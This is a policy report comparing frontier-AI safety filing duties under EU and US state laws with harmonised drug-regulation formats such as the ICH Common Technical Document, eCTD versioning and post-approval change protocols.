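# Shared filing formats in drug regulation and finance as models for frontier AI compliance

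## Why the same safety evidence is filed several times

Companies that sell a regulated product in several countries usually have to show the same things to several regulators. Drug companies, listed companies and banks have done this for decades, and their regulators have tried to reduce the repetition by agreeing on shared formats, shared rules, or both. Developers of the most capable AI models are now in a similar position. They have had to make safety filings under the European Union's AI Act since August 2025 and under a Californian law since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois will also require them from 1 January 2027. A filing here means a document that a company must send to a regulator or publish under a law.

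Take a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that releases one new model in December 2026, in Europe and across the United States. Going by the two newer state laws and by a comparison of all four regimes that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, updated in July 2026, it owes the following:

- Brussels: a safety framework, a model report before release and a report on any serious incident, all to the EU's AI Office.
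- Sacramento: a published safety framework and model report, plus incident reports and quarterly risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
- Albany: registration with a new office in the Department of Financial Services by 1 January 2027, and from that day much the same set as in Sacramento.
- Springfield: a disclosure statement, model reports, incident reports and quarterly risk summaries from 1 January 2027, then a safety framework and a yearly outside audit from 2028.

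The Brussels line assumes that the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it; a company that declines, as Meta did, has to show compliance by some other adequate means. The December date also matters a little, because New York and Illinois require a model report when a developer deploys a new model or substantially modifies an old one. A model released before the New Year therefore needs no report in either state until it is next substantially modified. The developer has to register sooner than that, and New York's registration portal is already open, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

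Legal definitions vary, but in this report a frontier developer is a company that trains AI models above the computing thresholds in the EU and US state laws. The thresholds are measured in arithmetic operations used for training, and are set at 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in the three states. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore normally need filings in the EU but not in the states, although the EU's AI Office can exempt a model above its threshold or include one below it.

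A safety framework is a developer's document on how it assesses and limits severe risks across its models. It covers which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous, what the developer does when a model reaches them, and who in the company decides. A model report, which the state laws call a transparency report, covers the risks, tests and safeguards of one model. An incident report is a notice to an authority, due within a fixed time, that a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm. Much of the evidence for frameworks and model reports comes from evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. A typical evaluation tests whether a model can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, and its conditions include whether the testers had disabled the model's refusals.

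Suppose that in 2027 a developer tests whether its next model can break into computer networks unaided, and its own staff already use that model. The result goes into the EU model report, which has to justify why the model's risks are acceptable. It also goes into the public model report. One public report may be enough for all the states, since both the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* accept a larger publication, such as the "system card" that developers already publish with a new model. (The Illinois details here and below come from the engrossed bill, a stage before the signed law.) But California, New York and Illinois each collect their own confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The same test result therefore appears in five documents, and from 2028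 the Illinois auditor can look at it as well.

Much of the repeated filing comes from states copying one another's laws without merging the duties. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) points out that Illinois's law closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the Californian and New York laws. The New York and Illinois laws each contain a clause that makes their duties cumulative with those under any other law, so meeting one state's requirements does not satisfy another's.

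Rules outside the United States are similar too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. All nine include a safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. They differ on which models, which risks and how much harm they cover.

### Four remedies

Regulators can respond to duplication in at least four ways, and each commits them to more than the one before.

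The lightest option is a common format, an agreed structure for filings that leaves each regulator free to judge the contents by its own rules. Drug companies have one in the Common Technical Document, a five-part dossier for marketing applications. An AI version would put the virus test result under the same heading in every file. Officials in Brussels and Albany would then read the same pages but could still reach opposite conclusions.

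A common standard settles what companies must measure or achieve, as well as how they report it. For the virus test, the authorities would agree on the tasks, whether to leave the model's refusals switched on, and what score counts as dangerous. Two developers with equally capable models would then report comparable numbers.

The state laws have nothing like that and leave each developer to define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The states also disagree on whether outsiders must check a developer's work. According to CSIS, New York's legislators started with a third-party requirement but dropped it after fierce opposition, and California's added one in July 2025 and later removed it. Illinois kept its requirement.

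Equivalence means that one authority accepts compliance with another authority's rules in place of compliance with its own. Under the Illinois bill, the state can designate a federal law whose incident reporting and outside audit requirements are at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal law instead. The state treats that developer as compliant, and a breach of the federal rules counts as a breach of the Illinois act.

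New York's clause is narrower because it covers only incident reports, and the developer still has to send the state a copy. Neither clause extends to EU law or to the law of another state, and Congress has so far passed little that either clause could apply to. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes several bipartisan bills that would require audits, incident reporting and testing before release, but none had become law by late November 2026.

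Reliance means that a regulator uses another regulator's assessment when making its own decision. If the AI Office had examined a model report and written down its doubts about the virus test, New York's office could start from that assessment instead of the raw results when it looked at the same developer.

It is debatable whether reliance demands more than equivalence, since a regulator that relies on another's assessment still makes the final decision. The argument that it does is that officials judge equivalence once, by comparing two sets of rules, whereas reliance means trusting another office's judgement on every model. It also means seeing confidential material. New York's act lets its office share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other governmental bodies, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes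 an existing financial-regulatory platform as the secure channel between states. That would let states exchange filings, but reliance also requires the receiving office to get the sending office's assessment of them and trust it.

American states have come close to a common format for safety filings, but they differ in how much detail they require. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that New York and California mandate identical frameworks and transparency reports, and the ten topics that Illinois prescribes for a framework match New York's almost word for word. A developer can write one text for all three states. Yet New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics, while the Illinois bill requires only a description of how it "approaches" them, and METR reads New York's law as requiring a more detailed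 framework than California's. Because each state enforces its own law, the same page on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could satisfy one state and bring a penalty in another.

The gap between the state laws and the EU's rules is much wider. The EU's list of risks includes harmful manipulation, which the state laws leave out. The states also count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. If a shared file included a chapter showing that the model is unusually good at changing how people vote, the AI Office would have to weigh it, but California officials would find little in their law that applied to it.

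### Three costs

Complaints about overlapping AI laws tend to treat several different burdens as one. In January 2026 the Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argued that similar state laws on the same risks produce "more friction, not more coherence". New York has since amended its law to bring it closer to California's, although *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) still finds marked differences. In November Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) described the three state laws together as a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting. Both descriptions can be true, since a developer may face nearly the same demand three times. The size of the burden then depends on what the developer has to repeat.

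Rewriting the same results for different readers is the most visible burden of repeated filing and probably the smallest. Staff turn one set of results into a confidential report for Brussels, a public one for the website and summaries for three state agencies, and must keep all the versions consistent as the model changes. An inconsistency can be expensive, because the New York and Illinois texts both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A common format directly reduces this work. It would save little on public model reports in the states, where one publication can already serve. More of the saving would come from the quarterly summaries and from the overlap between the European and American reports.

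Repeating the same test adds expense and, above all, delay. The Code of Practice recommends giving outside evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release. If a second authority then required its own round of testing, the release would be delayed by about four more weeks. The number of possible testers is growing. According to CSIS, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In November, New York launched a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate AI systems independently. For now, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

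Some of this repetition is useful. A second tester can catch a mistake in the first result, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, set up the centre because she did not want to take the companies at their word. Repeating a test is wasteful when the only reason is that the first report left out how the testers ran it. A shared file could prevent that if it recorded the version of the model, the state of its safeguards, the tools the model had and the time the testers spent. Even then, a common format would not oblige the second authority to accept the result.

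Regulators contradict each other less often than complaints about a patchwork suggest. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* stresses that state requirements are not uniform, contrasting New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports with California's 15 days. But a developer that reports everything within 72 hours meets both deadlines, and an Illinois audit breaks no rule in California. These differences add work, whereas a contradiction arises when one authority requires what another forbids. The clearest recent candidate came from outside the safety laws. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive barring non-US citizens from Mythos and Fable, two models from the developer Anthropic. The Code of Practice expects independent evaluators to have adequate access to a new model, which a developer could hardly give a European tester under such an order.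 A shared file would at most reveal such a conflict sooner, and governments would have to resolve it between themselves.

A shared file can cut most of the duplicate writing and some of the duplicate testing, but it does very little about contradictions. How far this holds in practice is easier to judge from drug regulation and finance, where similar efforts are old enough to have measurable results, than from AI, where the earliest filings date from August 2025. Drug regulators adopted a common format but continued to make separate decisions. Accounting standard-setters tried to merge two sets of rules before the emphasis moved to accepting both. Bank supervisors agreed on capital rules and reporting templates that still produce different numbers for similar risks.

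## 1990–2003: One drug dossier for three regulators

In the 1980s, a company that wanted to sell a new medicine in the United States, Europe and Japan needed separate approval in each, and often repeated paperwork and studies to get it. The three regions made up about 90% of the drug market when work on common rules began, according to *The Distributional Effects of Transnational Pharmaceutical Regulation* (Berman, 2012).

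The paperwork multiplied because each region's regulator wanted the same results arranged differently. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline M4 (R4) on common technical document (CTD)* (2021) describes the three practices. Applicants in Japan wrote a GAIYO, which organised and summarised the technical information. Europe required "expert reports" and tabulated summaries, and recommended written summaries. American applicants followed Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on the format of a New Drug Application. A company applying in all three regions therefore had to summarise the same animal and human studies three times, and a full application could run to hundreds of thousands of pages.

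Some studies had to be repeated too. Until 1985, the FDA did not approve drugs based on foreign trials alone, according to Lee's 2005 law-review comment *What Is Past Is Prologue*. A company that had tested its drug only on German patients had to run another trial in America. For long-term toxicity studies in animals, Europe accepted six months of dosing, while the FDA required twelve. One twelve-month study could in principle satisfy both, so this difference probably delayed companies more often than it made them run a second study.

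Companies usually patent a drug before they apply for approval, so every month of delay shortens their monopoly. Joel Lexchin, a Canadian physician and health-policy scholar, argues in The Medicine Maker's *Harmonization Regulation Goes Global* that money is the main force behind harmonisation. He points out that even a company that repeats no trials still pays to assemble the same information in different formats.

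### Companies and regulators at one table

The European Community had begun to align its members' drug rules in the 1980s, as it moved towards a single market. According to Lönngren, a former head of the European Medicines Agency, plans for doing the same with the United States and Japan took shape at a conference of drug regulators in Paris in 1989. In April 1990 the European drug industry's federation hosted a meeting in Brussels that set up the International Conference on Harmonisation, or ICH. (It became the International Council for Harmonisation in 2015.)

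ICH's six founding parties were the FDA, the European Commission, Japan's health ministry and an industry association from each of their regions. The World Health Organization, Canada and the European Free Trade Association attended as observers, and an international federation of drug manufacturers ran the secretariat.

Companies helped write the rules that would bind them, which was unusual. Industry and regulators had equal numbers of seats on the Steering Committee, which chose the topics, and in the expert working groups, which drafted the texts. The committee and the groups decided by consensus. The main argument for this arrangement, which Berman makes, is that companies had far more staff, money and technical knowledge than the agencies, which needed that knowledge to keep their rules up to date.

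Critics replied that commercial interests drove the process and that ICH struggled to keep public health in view. Patient groups had no seat. The World Health Organization was supposed to speak for countries outside the three regions, but Berman finds no evidence that the drafters considered those countries' interests. Yet many of those countries later adopted the rules. She argues that ICH's standards for manufacturing and clinical trials raised costs in a way that favoured large exporters over small local producers.

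The settlement on toxicity studies gives the critics some support. In 1998 the parties agreed on six months of dosing in rodents and nine in other animals. The FDA had previously required twelve months for both, while Europe had required six for non-rodents. The British drug industry's association backed the Centre for Medicines Research, which had argued that six months was enough. Whether patients lost anything depends on how often the later months reveal harm that a shorter study misses. Lee reports that the parties studied the question before they compromised, so the outcome was not simply a concession to industry.

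Each guideline goes through five steps, which EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, a course for patients and the public, sets out:

1. A working group of experts from agencies and companies writes a draft that all its members accept.
2. The regulators adopt the draft and publish it for comment in their regions.
3. The working group, still including the industry's delegates, discusses the comments and revises the text.
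4. The regulators alone sign the final version.
5. Each region puts the guideline into effect by its own procedure. In the EU, the committee that assesses human medicines formally adopts it and publishes it like any other EU guideline.

The dates in FDA's *Q6A Specifications* show how long this could take. The guideline covers the tests a chemical drug must pass and the acceptable limits for the results. The FDA published the draft on 25 November 1997 and took comments until 26 January 1998. The three agencies endorsed the final text on 6 October 1999, almost two years after the draft. The FDA's notice of the finished guidance cites a regulation of September 2000, so American companies waited at least another eleven months for it.

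It is less clear how much control regulators had over Step 4 in those years. They endorsed the final texts, and a guideline took effect in a region only after that region's regulator adopted it. But the Steering Committee, half of whose members came from industry, also had to approve each guideline at that step. *Transnational pharmacogovernance*, a study of how drug rules converge across borders, describes the first 25 years as joint decision-making by regulators and trade associations. ICH did not agree to give regulators the final say on adoption until 2012, after criticism that industry representatives were chairing committees that set regulatory standards.

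### Tests first, format second

ICH spent most of its first decade on what companies should test and how, and agreed on the dossier last. The table lists some of the main agreements in order.

| Date | Subject | What the parties settled |
|---|---|---|
| October 1994 | Exposure of patients | How many people should take a drug, and for how long, before regulators judge its safety |
| November 1995 | Cancer studies | Which drugs need carcinogenicity studies |
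| 1996 | Good clinical practice | The duties of the investigators, sponsors, monitors and review boards in a trial |
| February 1998 | Foreign trial data | How ethnic differences affect the use of trials from another region |
| September 1998 | Long-term toxicity | Six months of dosing in rodents, nine in other animals |
| October 1999 | Specifications | Tests and acceptance limits for chemical drugs |
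| November 2000 | Common Technical Document | The order and headings of the dossier |

The 1994 meeting, covered in The Pharma Letter's *ICH moves into regulatory communications*, also settled definitions for the urgent reporting of side effects. In the same year ICH adopted a shared medical dictionary so that a reaction would be recorded under the same name in different countries.

By the time the dossier format arrived, ICH had harmonised more than 45 topics, according to Henney's *A Decade of Harmonization* (2000). ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021) counts nearly 30 guidelines for the same decade, presumably because one guideline can cover several topics. Henney, then the FDA's commissioner, was speaking at an ICH conference and had every reason to give the larger number. Neither figure measures how much changed. Lee notes that the regions already largely agreed on what many of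 the guidelines covered, as with the 1995 text on cancer studies, though the toxicity compromise was harder to reach.

Agreeing on the tests before the format made the dossier more useful. If ICH had agreed on the format in 1991, long-term animal studies would have had the same heading everywhere. A six-month study filed under that heading, however, would have satisfied regulators in Europe but not in the United States. Lee argues that the common dossier could succeed only if all three agencies committed to basically the same set of information. Nobody tried the reverse order, so the history does not prove that the tests had to come first. But after ten years of work on tests, most of the headings in the dossier referred to studies that the three agencies had already discussed.

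### From agreement to use

ICH's Steering Committee released the draft Common Technical Document (CTD) on 20 July 2000, comments closed in September, and the committee approved the final text in San Diego on 8 November. These formal steps took less than four months, compared with almost two years for the specifications guideline, although drafting of the CTD had begun earlier. The FDA issued its version in November, and according to its *Guidance for Industry*, that version came in four documents, one on the overall organisation and one each on quality, efficacy and safety.

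Bringing the format into regular use took more than two and a half years. The European Medicines Agency's *Common technical document for the registration of pharmaceuticals for human use* (2003) gives 1 July 2003 as the date the quality part took legal effect in Europe. In the United States, the FDA's version only recommended the format to applicants. According to Berman, regulators usually issue ICH's guidelines as legally non-binding guidance.

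Much of the delay came from small questions that matter when thousands of people have to file the same way. The 2000 text had many headings, but applicants asked where one document should end and the next begin. In September 2002 ICH renumbered the sections, partly to suit electronic filing, and added an annex on how finely to divide the file. The annex defines a paper document as a set of consecutively numbered pages separated from the rest by a tab, and an electronic document as a file. A company must keep the divisions it chooses for the life of the dossier, because it updates the dossier by replacing whole documents. ICH also specified margins that would print on both A4 and American letter paper, and recommended 12-point Times New Roman.

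ICH continued to receive questions and published four sets of answers between September 2002 and June 2004. In a press release from its July 2003 meeting in Brussels, it still described implementation as a major focus of discussion (ICH 2003). Coghill, a Washington reporter, wrote soon afterwards that companies would no longer have to reformat their applications for each of the three regulators. Lee was more cautious in 2005, writing only that portions of the CTD had been implemented in one or more of the regions.

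### The five modules

The dossier has five modules, but only Modules 2 to 5 are common to all three regulators. ICH's diagram labels Module 1 "not part of the CTD", although it is usually counted as one of the five.

- Module 1 holds administrative papers for one region, such as the application form and the proposed label. Each regulator decides what goes into it and in what format.
- Module 2 holds the summaries, in seven sections with a fixed order. After a table of contents and an introduction of about one page come a summary of quality, an overview of the non-clinical evidence, an overview of the clinical evidence, and then longer summaries of each of those two bodies of evidence.
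- Module 3 covers quality, meaning what the drug consists of, how the company makes it, how it tests each batch and how long the product keeps. It treats the active substance and the finished product separately.
- Module 4 contains the non-clinical study reports, on pharmacology, on how the body absorbs and clears the drug, and on toxicity. The six-month and nine-month animal studies go here.
- Module 5 contains the reports of studies in people, with a table that lists all of them.

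The arrangement lets an assessor start with a short text and go deeper where needed. For a new medicine, according to EUPATI, Modules 3 to 5 together typically run to 200,000 pages or more, a summary to up to a few hundred, and an overview to about 30. Quality has a single summary, while the animal and human evidence each have both an overview and a longer summary.

Suppose a company tests a drug for high blood pressure in a one-year trial, with 600 patients taking the drug and 600 taking a placebo. Blood pressure falls by 9 points more on the drug, but 36 patients on the drug faint, compared with 6 on the placebo.

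The full report, covering the trial's design, patients, analysis and results, goes into section 5.3. The trial also gets one row in section 5.2, the list of all clinical studies, where an assessor can see whether the company ran other trials that went less well.

Module 2 covers the same trial in several places. Section 2.7.6 summarizes it. Section 2.7.3, on efficacy, compares the 9-point fall with the results of the company's other trials in the same disease. If the company also wanted to sell the drug for heart failure, it would normally write a second efficacy document, because the format calls for one per medical use unless the uses are closely related. Section 2.7.4, on safety, combines the faints with side effects from every other trial of the drug, including trials for other conditions.

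The company writes the clinical overview in section 2.5 last, but assessors read it early. In it, the company has to argue that a 9-point fall is worth 30 extra faints among 600 patients, and perhaps that older patients should start on a lower dose. An assessor who doubts the argument can go from the overview to the safety summary and then to the trial report.

Modules 2 to 5 need not change from one region to the next, so applications to the FDA and the European agency can share them. The American Module 1 contains an FDA application form and the proposed American label, and the European one has its own form and label. The labels may differ even though they draw on the same trial. If American doctors usually begin treatment at a higher dose, the company might propose that dose in the United States and word the warning about fainting differently.

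The common modules also differ somewhat between regulators. Section 3.2.R of Module 3 covers regional information, and the guideline refers applicants to regional rules for it. Agencies can request additional documents too. Lee warns that too many such requests would defeat the purpose of a common form, which is a fair worry because the guideline doesn't limit them.

### What the format leaves open

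ICH was explicit that the CTD does not tell companies which studies to run. The guideline, as published by the European Medicines Agency, "merely indicates an appropriate format for the data that have been acquired". It also sets no threshold for approval, so for the blood-pressure drug it does not specify how large a fall in blood pressure would justify one additional case of fainting. The FDA could approve the drug and Europe refuse it after reading identical files, without either misapplying the CTD.

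The CTD could only save a company from writing up the same study three times, whereas the guidelines on toxicity, foreign trial data and the conduct of trials could make a study unnecessary. *Transnational pharmacogovernance* describes the CTD as a standard that reduced duplicate testing, but the text of the CTD guideline makes that hard to accept, at least as a direct effect. Molzon, Giaquinto, Lindstrom and colleagues (2011) distinguish the requirements from the format and attribute the lighter burden on companies and regulators to harmonising both.

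Lee also took the CTD's adoption as a sign that the agencies were willing to require common information, accept foreign trials and move towards recognising each other's approvals. The earlier guidelines at least partly support the first two claims, but his evidence for the third was indirect, and he conceded that ICH had never declared mutual recognition a goal. Henney, speaking the day after the agreement, said only that the standard file could "potentially open the door" to more cooperation between reviewers. Europe had already tried a procedure in which one country's approval could count in others, but companies seldom used it because each country was free to refuse.

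The CTD also leaves some of the content open. Applicants must keep the overall order, but they may change the layout of the non-clinical and clinical summaries if that presents the results better. ICH is now revising the quality part, and its May 2025 draft, published in the United States as FDA's *The Common Technical Document for the Registration of Pharmaceuticals for Human Use*, keeps much of this freedom. The examples in the draft are not requirements, and applicants must consult regional guidelines to decide which sections apply to their product. ICH hopes that one version of the quality file will "ideally" serve every country, but where national law requires more, the company may add it in the relevant section.

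## 2003–2026: What the shared drug dossier left separate

After regulators adopted the common dossier, they still decided separately whether to approve each drug. They also kept separate copies of the file, which diverged whenever the company changed how it made the drug.

### How often the FDA and Europe agree

The fullest comparison of decisions by the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) comes from officials of the two agencies. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2019) covers 107 applications from 2014 to 2016 on which both agencies had reached an outcome. The agencies agreed on 91% of them at the first decision. According to Paquet, who summarised the study for lawyers, agreement rose to 98% once companies had resubmitted refused applications or asked for a re-examination. The two remaining disagreements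 were over the fertility drug corifollitropin alfa and the muscular dystrophy drug ataluren, which EMA had approved and the FDA had not.

Some of the early disagreement came from procedure. In most of the split cases, the FDA turned down a drug that EMA approved. But Brennan (2019) reports in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* that most of the FDA's second-round approvals relied on extra data that EMA had already received during its first review. EMA can stop the review clock while a company answers a question, whereas the FDA often refuses the application and lets the company apply again. The same missing study could therefore lead to a pause in Europe and a rejection in the United States.

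When the agencies did disagree, it was usually about whether the drug worked. EMA lists differences in the clinical data as the second most common cause. Companies more often applied to the FDA first, so the applications EMA received sometimes included another trial or longer follow-up of the same patients. That probably explains part of why the FDA gave 12 of 25 cancer drugs an accelerated approval, which depends on further evidence, while EMA gave 7 of the 25 one of its own provisional or exceptional approvals.

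The agencies later reached different conclusions from the same main trial of glutamine for sickle cell disease. The FDA approved the drug because patients taking it had, on average, fewer hospital visits for pain crises than patients on placebo. In 2019 EMA's expert committee concluded that the trial did not show a reduction in crises or in visits.

The FDA and EMA can also reach the same approval through different reasoning. *FDA first to global follow-on*, a 2026 study of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved by a fast route, classified 28 later EMA decisions. In 19 of them, EMA used the same main trial as the FDA but differed from the FDA on at least one of three points of analysis. The agencies agree more often on generic drugs, where the question is mostly whether a copy matches the original. In an FDA comparison for 2017 to 2020 that Kadam co-wrote, they reached the same outcome on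 95% of applications.

All these percentages, including the 98%, leave out drugs that only one agency ever assessed. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals between the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* found that, of 814 FDA approvals of drugs for rare diseases between 2011 and 2023, 271 had no EMA authorisation for the same use by the end of 2023. The consultancy CRA, in a report for the drug industry, counted 526 medicines that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2025 and found that 193 had no EMA approval. It attributes the gap mainly to companies not applying, so a patient in Europe may be waiting for a drug that EMA was never asked to assess.

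### How long other regulators wait for an application

The Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), a research group that compares drug regulators, measures the "submission gap" each year. This is the time between a company's first application anywhere and its application to a given authority. The table gives the median gap in days for new drugs that each authority approved in 2024 and 2025. The 2024 figures come from Al-Faruque (2025), *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times for new drugs*, and the 2025 figures come from Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator.

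| Authority | Approved in 2024 | Approved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (FDA) | 0 | 0 |
| European Union (EMA) | 49 | 69 |
| Switzerland | 417 | 569 |
| Canada | 262 | 670 |
| Australia | 219 | 700 |
| Japan | 727 | 807 |

The jumps in the medians for Canada and Australia may reflect a few old drugs arriving late, since Canada approved only 24 new drugs in 2024 and Australia 33. For Switzerland, at least, a direct comparison also shows a growing lag. Interpharma's *Benchmarking 2025* (2026), a joint study by the regulator and the Swiss drug industry, found that applications there came 362 days after those to EMA and 405 days after those to the FDA, both longer gaps than a year earlier.

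Companies mostly choose this delay themselves. In a study covered by Craven (2026), *Study: Price, therapeutic value impact international submission times for new drugs*, the health economist Irene Papanicolas and colleagues followed 241 drugs that the FDA or EMA approved between 2014 and 2018. The median delay in applying ranged from zero at the FDA to 18.5 months in Australia. Review times varied much less, from 9.2 months in Japan to 14.1 at the EMA. Companies applied about six months earlier for drugs of moderate or high medical value than for those of low value, and price and market size mattered too. A company can set its launch price in the United States, but elsewhere it usually has to negotiate with a body that assesses how much better the drug is.

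None of these studies isolates the effect of the CTD, because practically every application in them used the format and no study compares applications from before 2003 with later ones. The agencies had also agreed on many of the underlying tests. Zaide Frias, who headed EMA's evaluation of human medicines, credited the high agreement to closer cooperation since 2003, the year the format came into use. Measuring how much work the format saved would require data on the hours companies spent assembling applications before and after its introduction.

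All six authorities accept the same format, yet companies still apply to some of them about two years after the first. Writing the file was evidently not the main cause of the delay, although the gaps might be longer without a common format.

### The electronic dossier and its version history

A drug dossier keeps growing after approval, and regulators need to know which pages are current. The electronic CTD, or eCTD, handles this with a machine-readable index. The company sends its first application as sequence 0000 and each later submission as the next number. Every sequence contains only the new files and an index that records where each file belongs in the dossier, a checksum to detect corruption, and one of four operations:

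- *New* adds a document.
- *Replace* puts a document in the place of an earlier one, which the index identifies.
- *Append* adds to an earlier document without superseding it.
- *Delete* marks an earlier document as no longer relevant, though the regulator keeps the file.

Suppose the original application for the blood-pressure drug in the previous section gave a shelf life of two years. Once the company has data for a third year, it sends sequence 0007 with a new stability report and a "replace" instruction pointing to the report in sequence 0000. The assessor's software then shows the new report by default but can still bring up the old one. Anyone can reconstruct which documents the FDA had on a given day, which matters if patients are later harmed.

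The version of the eCTD in general use dates from 2008, and the FDA has required the format for most marketing applications since May 2017. The format handles simple replacements well but reorganisation badly. One document can replace only one other, so a company that splits a long report into three has to use a workaround. A company that misspells a manufacturer's name in a heading may have to delete the files under that heading and resend them.

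Version 4 of the dossier format, which ICH finished in December 2015, gives each document a permanent identifier. A company can then refer to a file the regulator already holds, even from another application, and can correct a heading without resending the documents under it. Adoption has been slow and uneven. The FDA has accepted version 4 since September 2024, but at first only for new applications, so older dossiers stayed in the earlier version. EMA planned to allow voluntary use from the end of 2025, and Japan set April 2026 as the date for compulsory use.

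Neither version links one regulator's history to another's. The FDA's sequence 0007 and EMA's sequence 0007 may contain different things. The two dossiers can start with identical common modules, but after five years of changes that the agencies cleared at different times, they can describe slightly different ways of making the same tablet.

### One manufacturing change, many approvals

A post-approval change is a change to an approved drug or its manufacture that the company must report to each regulator or submit for its approval. Companies make these changes constantly because suppliers close, machines wear out and demand grows. Regulators sort the changes by the risk that they will make the product worse, and the two largest systems do this in broadly similar ways.

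| Risk to the product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| High | The company files a supplement and waits for approval | Type II: the company waits for approval, normally after a 60-day assessment |
| Moderate | The company files a supplement and can ship after 30 days unless the FDA objects, or in some cases at once | Type IB: the company notifies the authority and waits 30 days |
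| Low | The company describes the change in its next annual report | Type IA: the company makes the change and notifies the authority within a year, or immediately for some changes |

The categories look alike, but each authority decides which changes belong in each one. Other countries have their own lists, and some require approval in the country of origin before they will review a change.

Suppose the blood-pressure company sells its tablets in 60 countries and wants to replace an ageing tablet press with a faster one. The FDA lets it ship after 30 days. Europe takes two months, thirty other countries take up to a year, and the last few take three years because they wait for another regulator's approval and then put the application in their own queue. Until the last country approves, the factory must run both presses, keep the two sets of tablets apart and track which countries may receive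 each. The company might reasonably keep the old press, even if the new one makes more uniform tablets.

Industry evidence suggests that the example is realistic. One Voice of Quality, a group of quality chiefs from large drug companies, estimates that a single change takes three to five years to clear worldwide. These companies want lighter rules, and their figure is not a measured average across all changes. *A Cohesive Vision for a Single Global CMC Dossier* (Algorri, Cauchon and colleagues, 2026), also written from industry, describes delays that can last several years. ("CMC" stands for chemistry, manufacturing and controls, the subject of Module 3.) The paper traces part of the problem to the original applications. Because regulators ask for different amounts of detail, a company registers different facts about the same product in different countries, and then has to maintain each set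 for as long as it sells the drug. If a mixing time appears in one country's file but not in another's, changing it requires a regulatory filing only in the first country.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

ICH's main answer is a guideline called Q12, finished in November 2019. Two of its tools matter here. The first separates the binding parts of a quality file, called *established conditions*, from the rest. A company cannot change these details without telling the regulator, because they are necessary to assure the product's quality. The company proposes a list of them, justifies it from its development studies and suggests a reporting category for each. The regulator accepts or amends the list.

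For the blood-pressure tablet, the file might describe twelve settings of the manufacturing process. The company shows that four of them affect how fast the tablet dissolves. If the regulator agrees, those four become established conditions, and the company can adjust the other eight under its own quality system, which inspectors check. Without such a list, the company has to work out from general rules which settings are binding, and it may file for a change to any of them to be safe.

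The second tool is a change protocol, formally a post-approval change management protocol. It moves most of the regulator's work to a date before the change:

1. The company describes the change it plans, such as the new tablet press, and the risks it sees.
2. It sets out the tests it will run and the results that would count as a pass. It might promise that three full batches will dissolve within the same limits as before.
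3. It proposes a reporting category for the finished change, usually lower than the change would otherwise need.
4. The regulator approves the protocol or asks for a stricter one.
5. The company installs the press, runs the tests and files the results under the agreed category. If a batch fails, it loses the concession and must use the ordinary route.

A protocol can save months when a company plans to make the same change at several factories, since one protocol can cover them all. It saves less across borders, because each regulator has to approve the protocol separately, and a regulator that does not use protocols will treat the change as if none existed. When ICH completed Q12 as a common standard, the EU, one of ICH's three founding regions, noted that established conditions did not fit its existing law on changes.

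The FDA handles changes to medical devices that contain AI with a tool much like the change protocol. The manufacturing problem is more acute for these devices, because the maker may want to retrain the software on new data several times a year and a significant change would normally need a new application. A law of December 2022 let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device, and the agency issued its final guidance for AI-enabled software in December 2024. A plan describes the specific modifications the maker intends, sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, and assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, including how several of them might interact.

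For example, the FDA might have cleared a program that flags suspected strokes on brain scans from two manufacturers' scanners, and the maker's plan might cover retraining it for a third manufacturer's. The protocol requires testing on 500 scans not used in training, detection of at least 90% of strokes on the new scanner, and no loss of accuracy on the old ones. If the retrained program detects 93%, the maker can release it without a new application, as long as it follows the plan's rules on keeping records and informing users. If it detects 86%, the maker has to keep the old version in use and needs a new application to lower the threshold.

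The plan works because the maker can name the change and the test beforehand. It covers only modifications that keep the device within its intended use, so the maker could not use it to make the stroke program diagnose tumours as well. General-purpose AI models fit this approach less easily because developers release new ones within months and may learn what a model can do only by testing it. The FDA published joint principles for such plans with the Canadian and British regulators in October 2023, but its authorisation of a plan does not bind the other two.

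### Rewriting the quality module

ICH is now trying to build change management into the dossier itself. Its revision of the quality part, M4Q(R2), would make the quality summary in Module 2 the main basis for assessment and Module 3 a store of supporting data. The main addition is a section called core quality information, which would contain everything about the drug that a company must keep up to date under regional rules on changes. The company would maintain that section for as long as it sells the product. The list of established conditions and the change protocols would also get fixed places in the summary.

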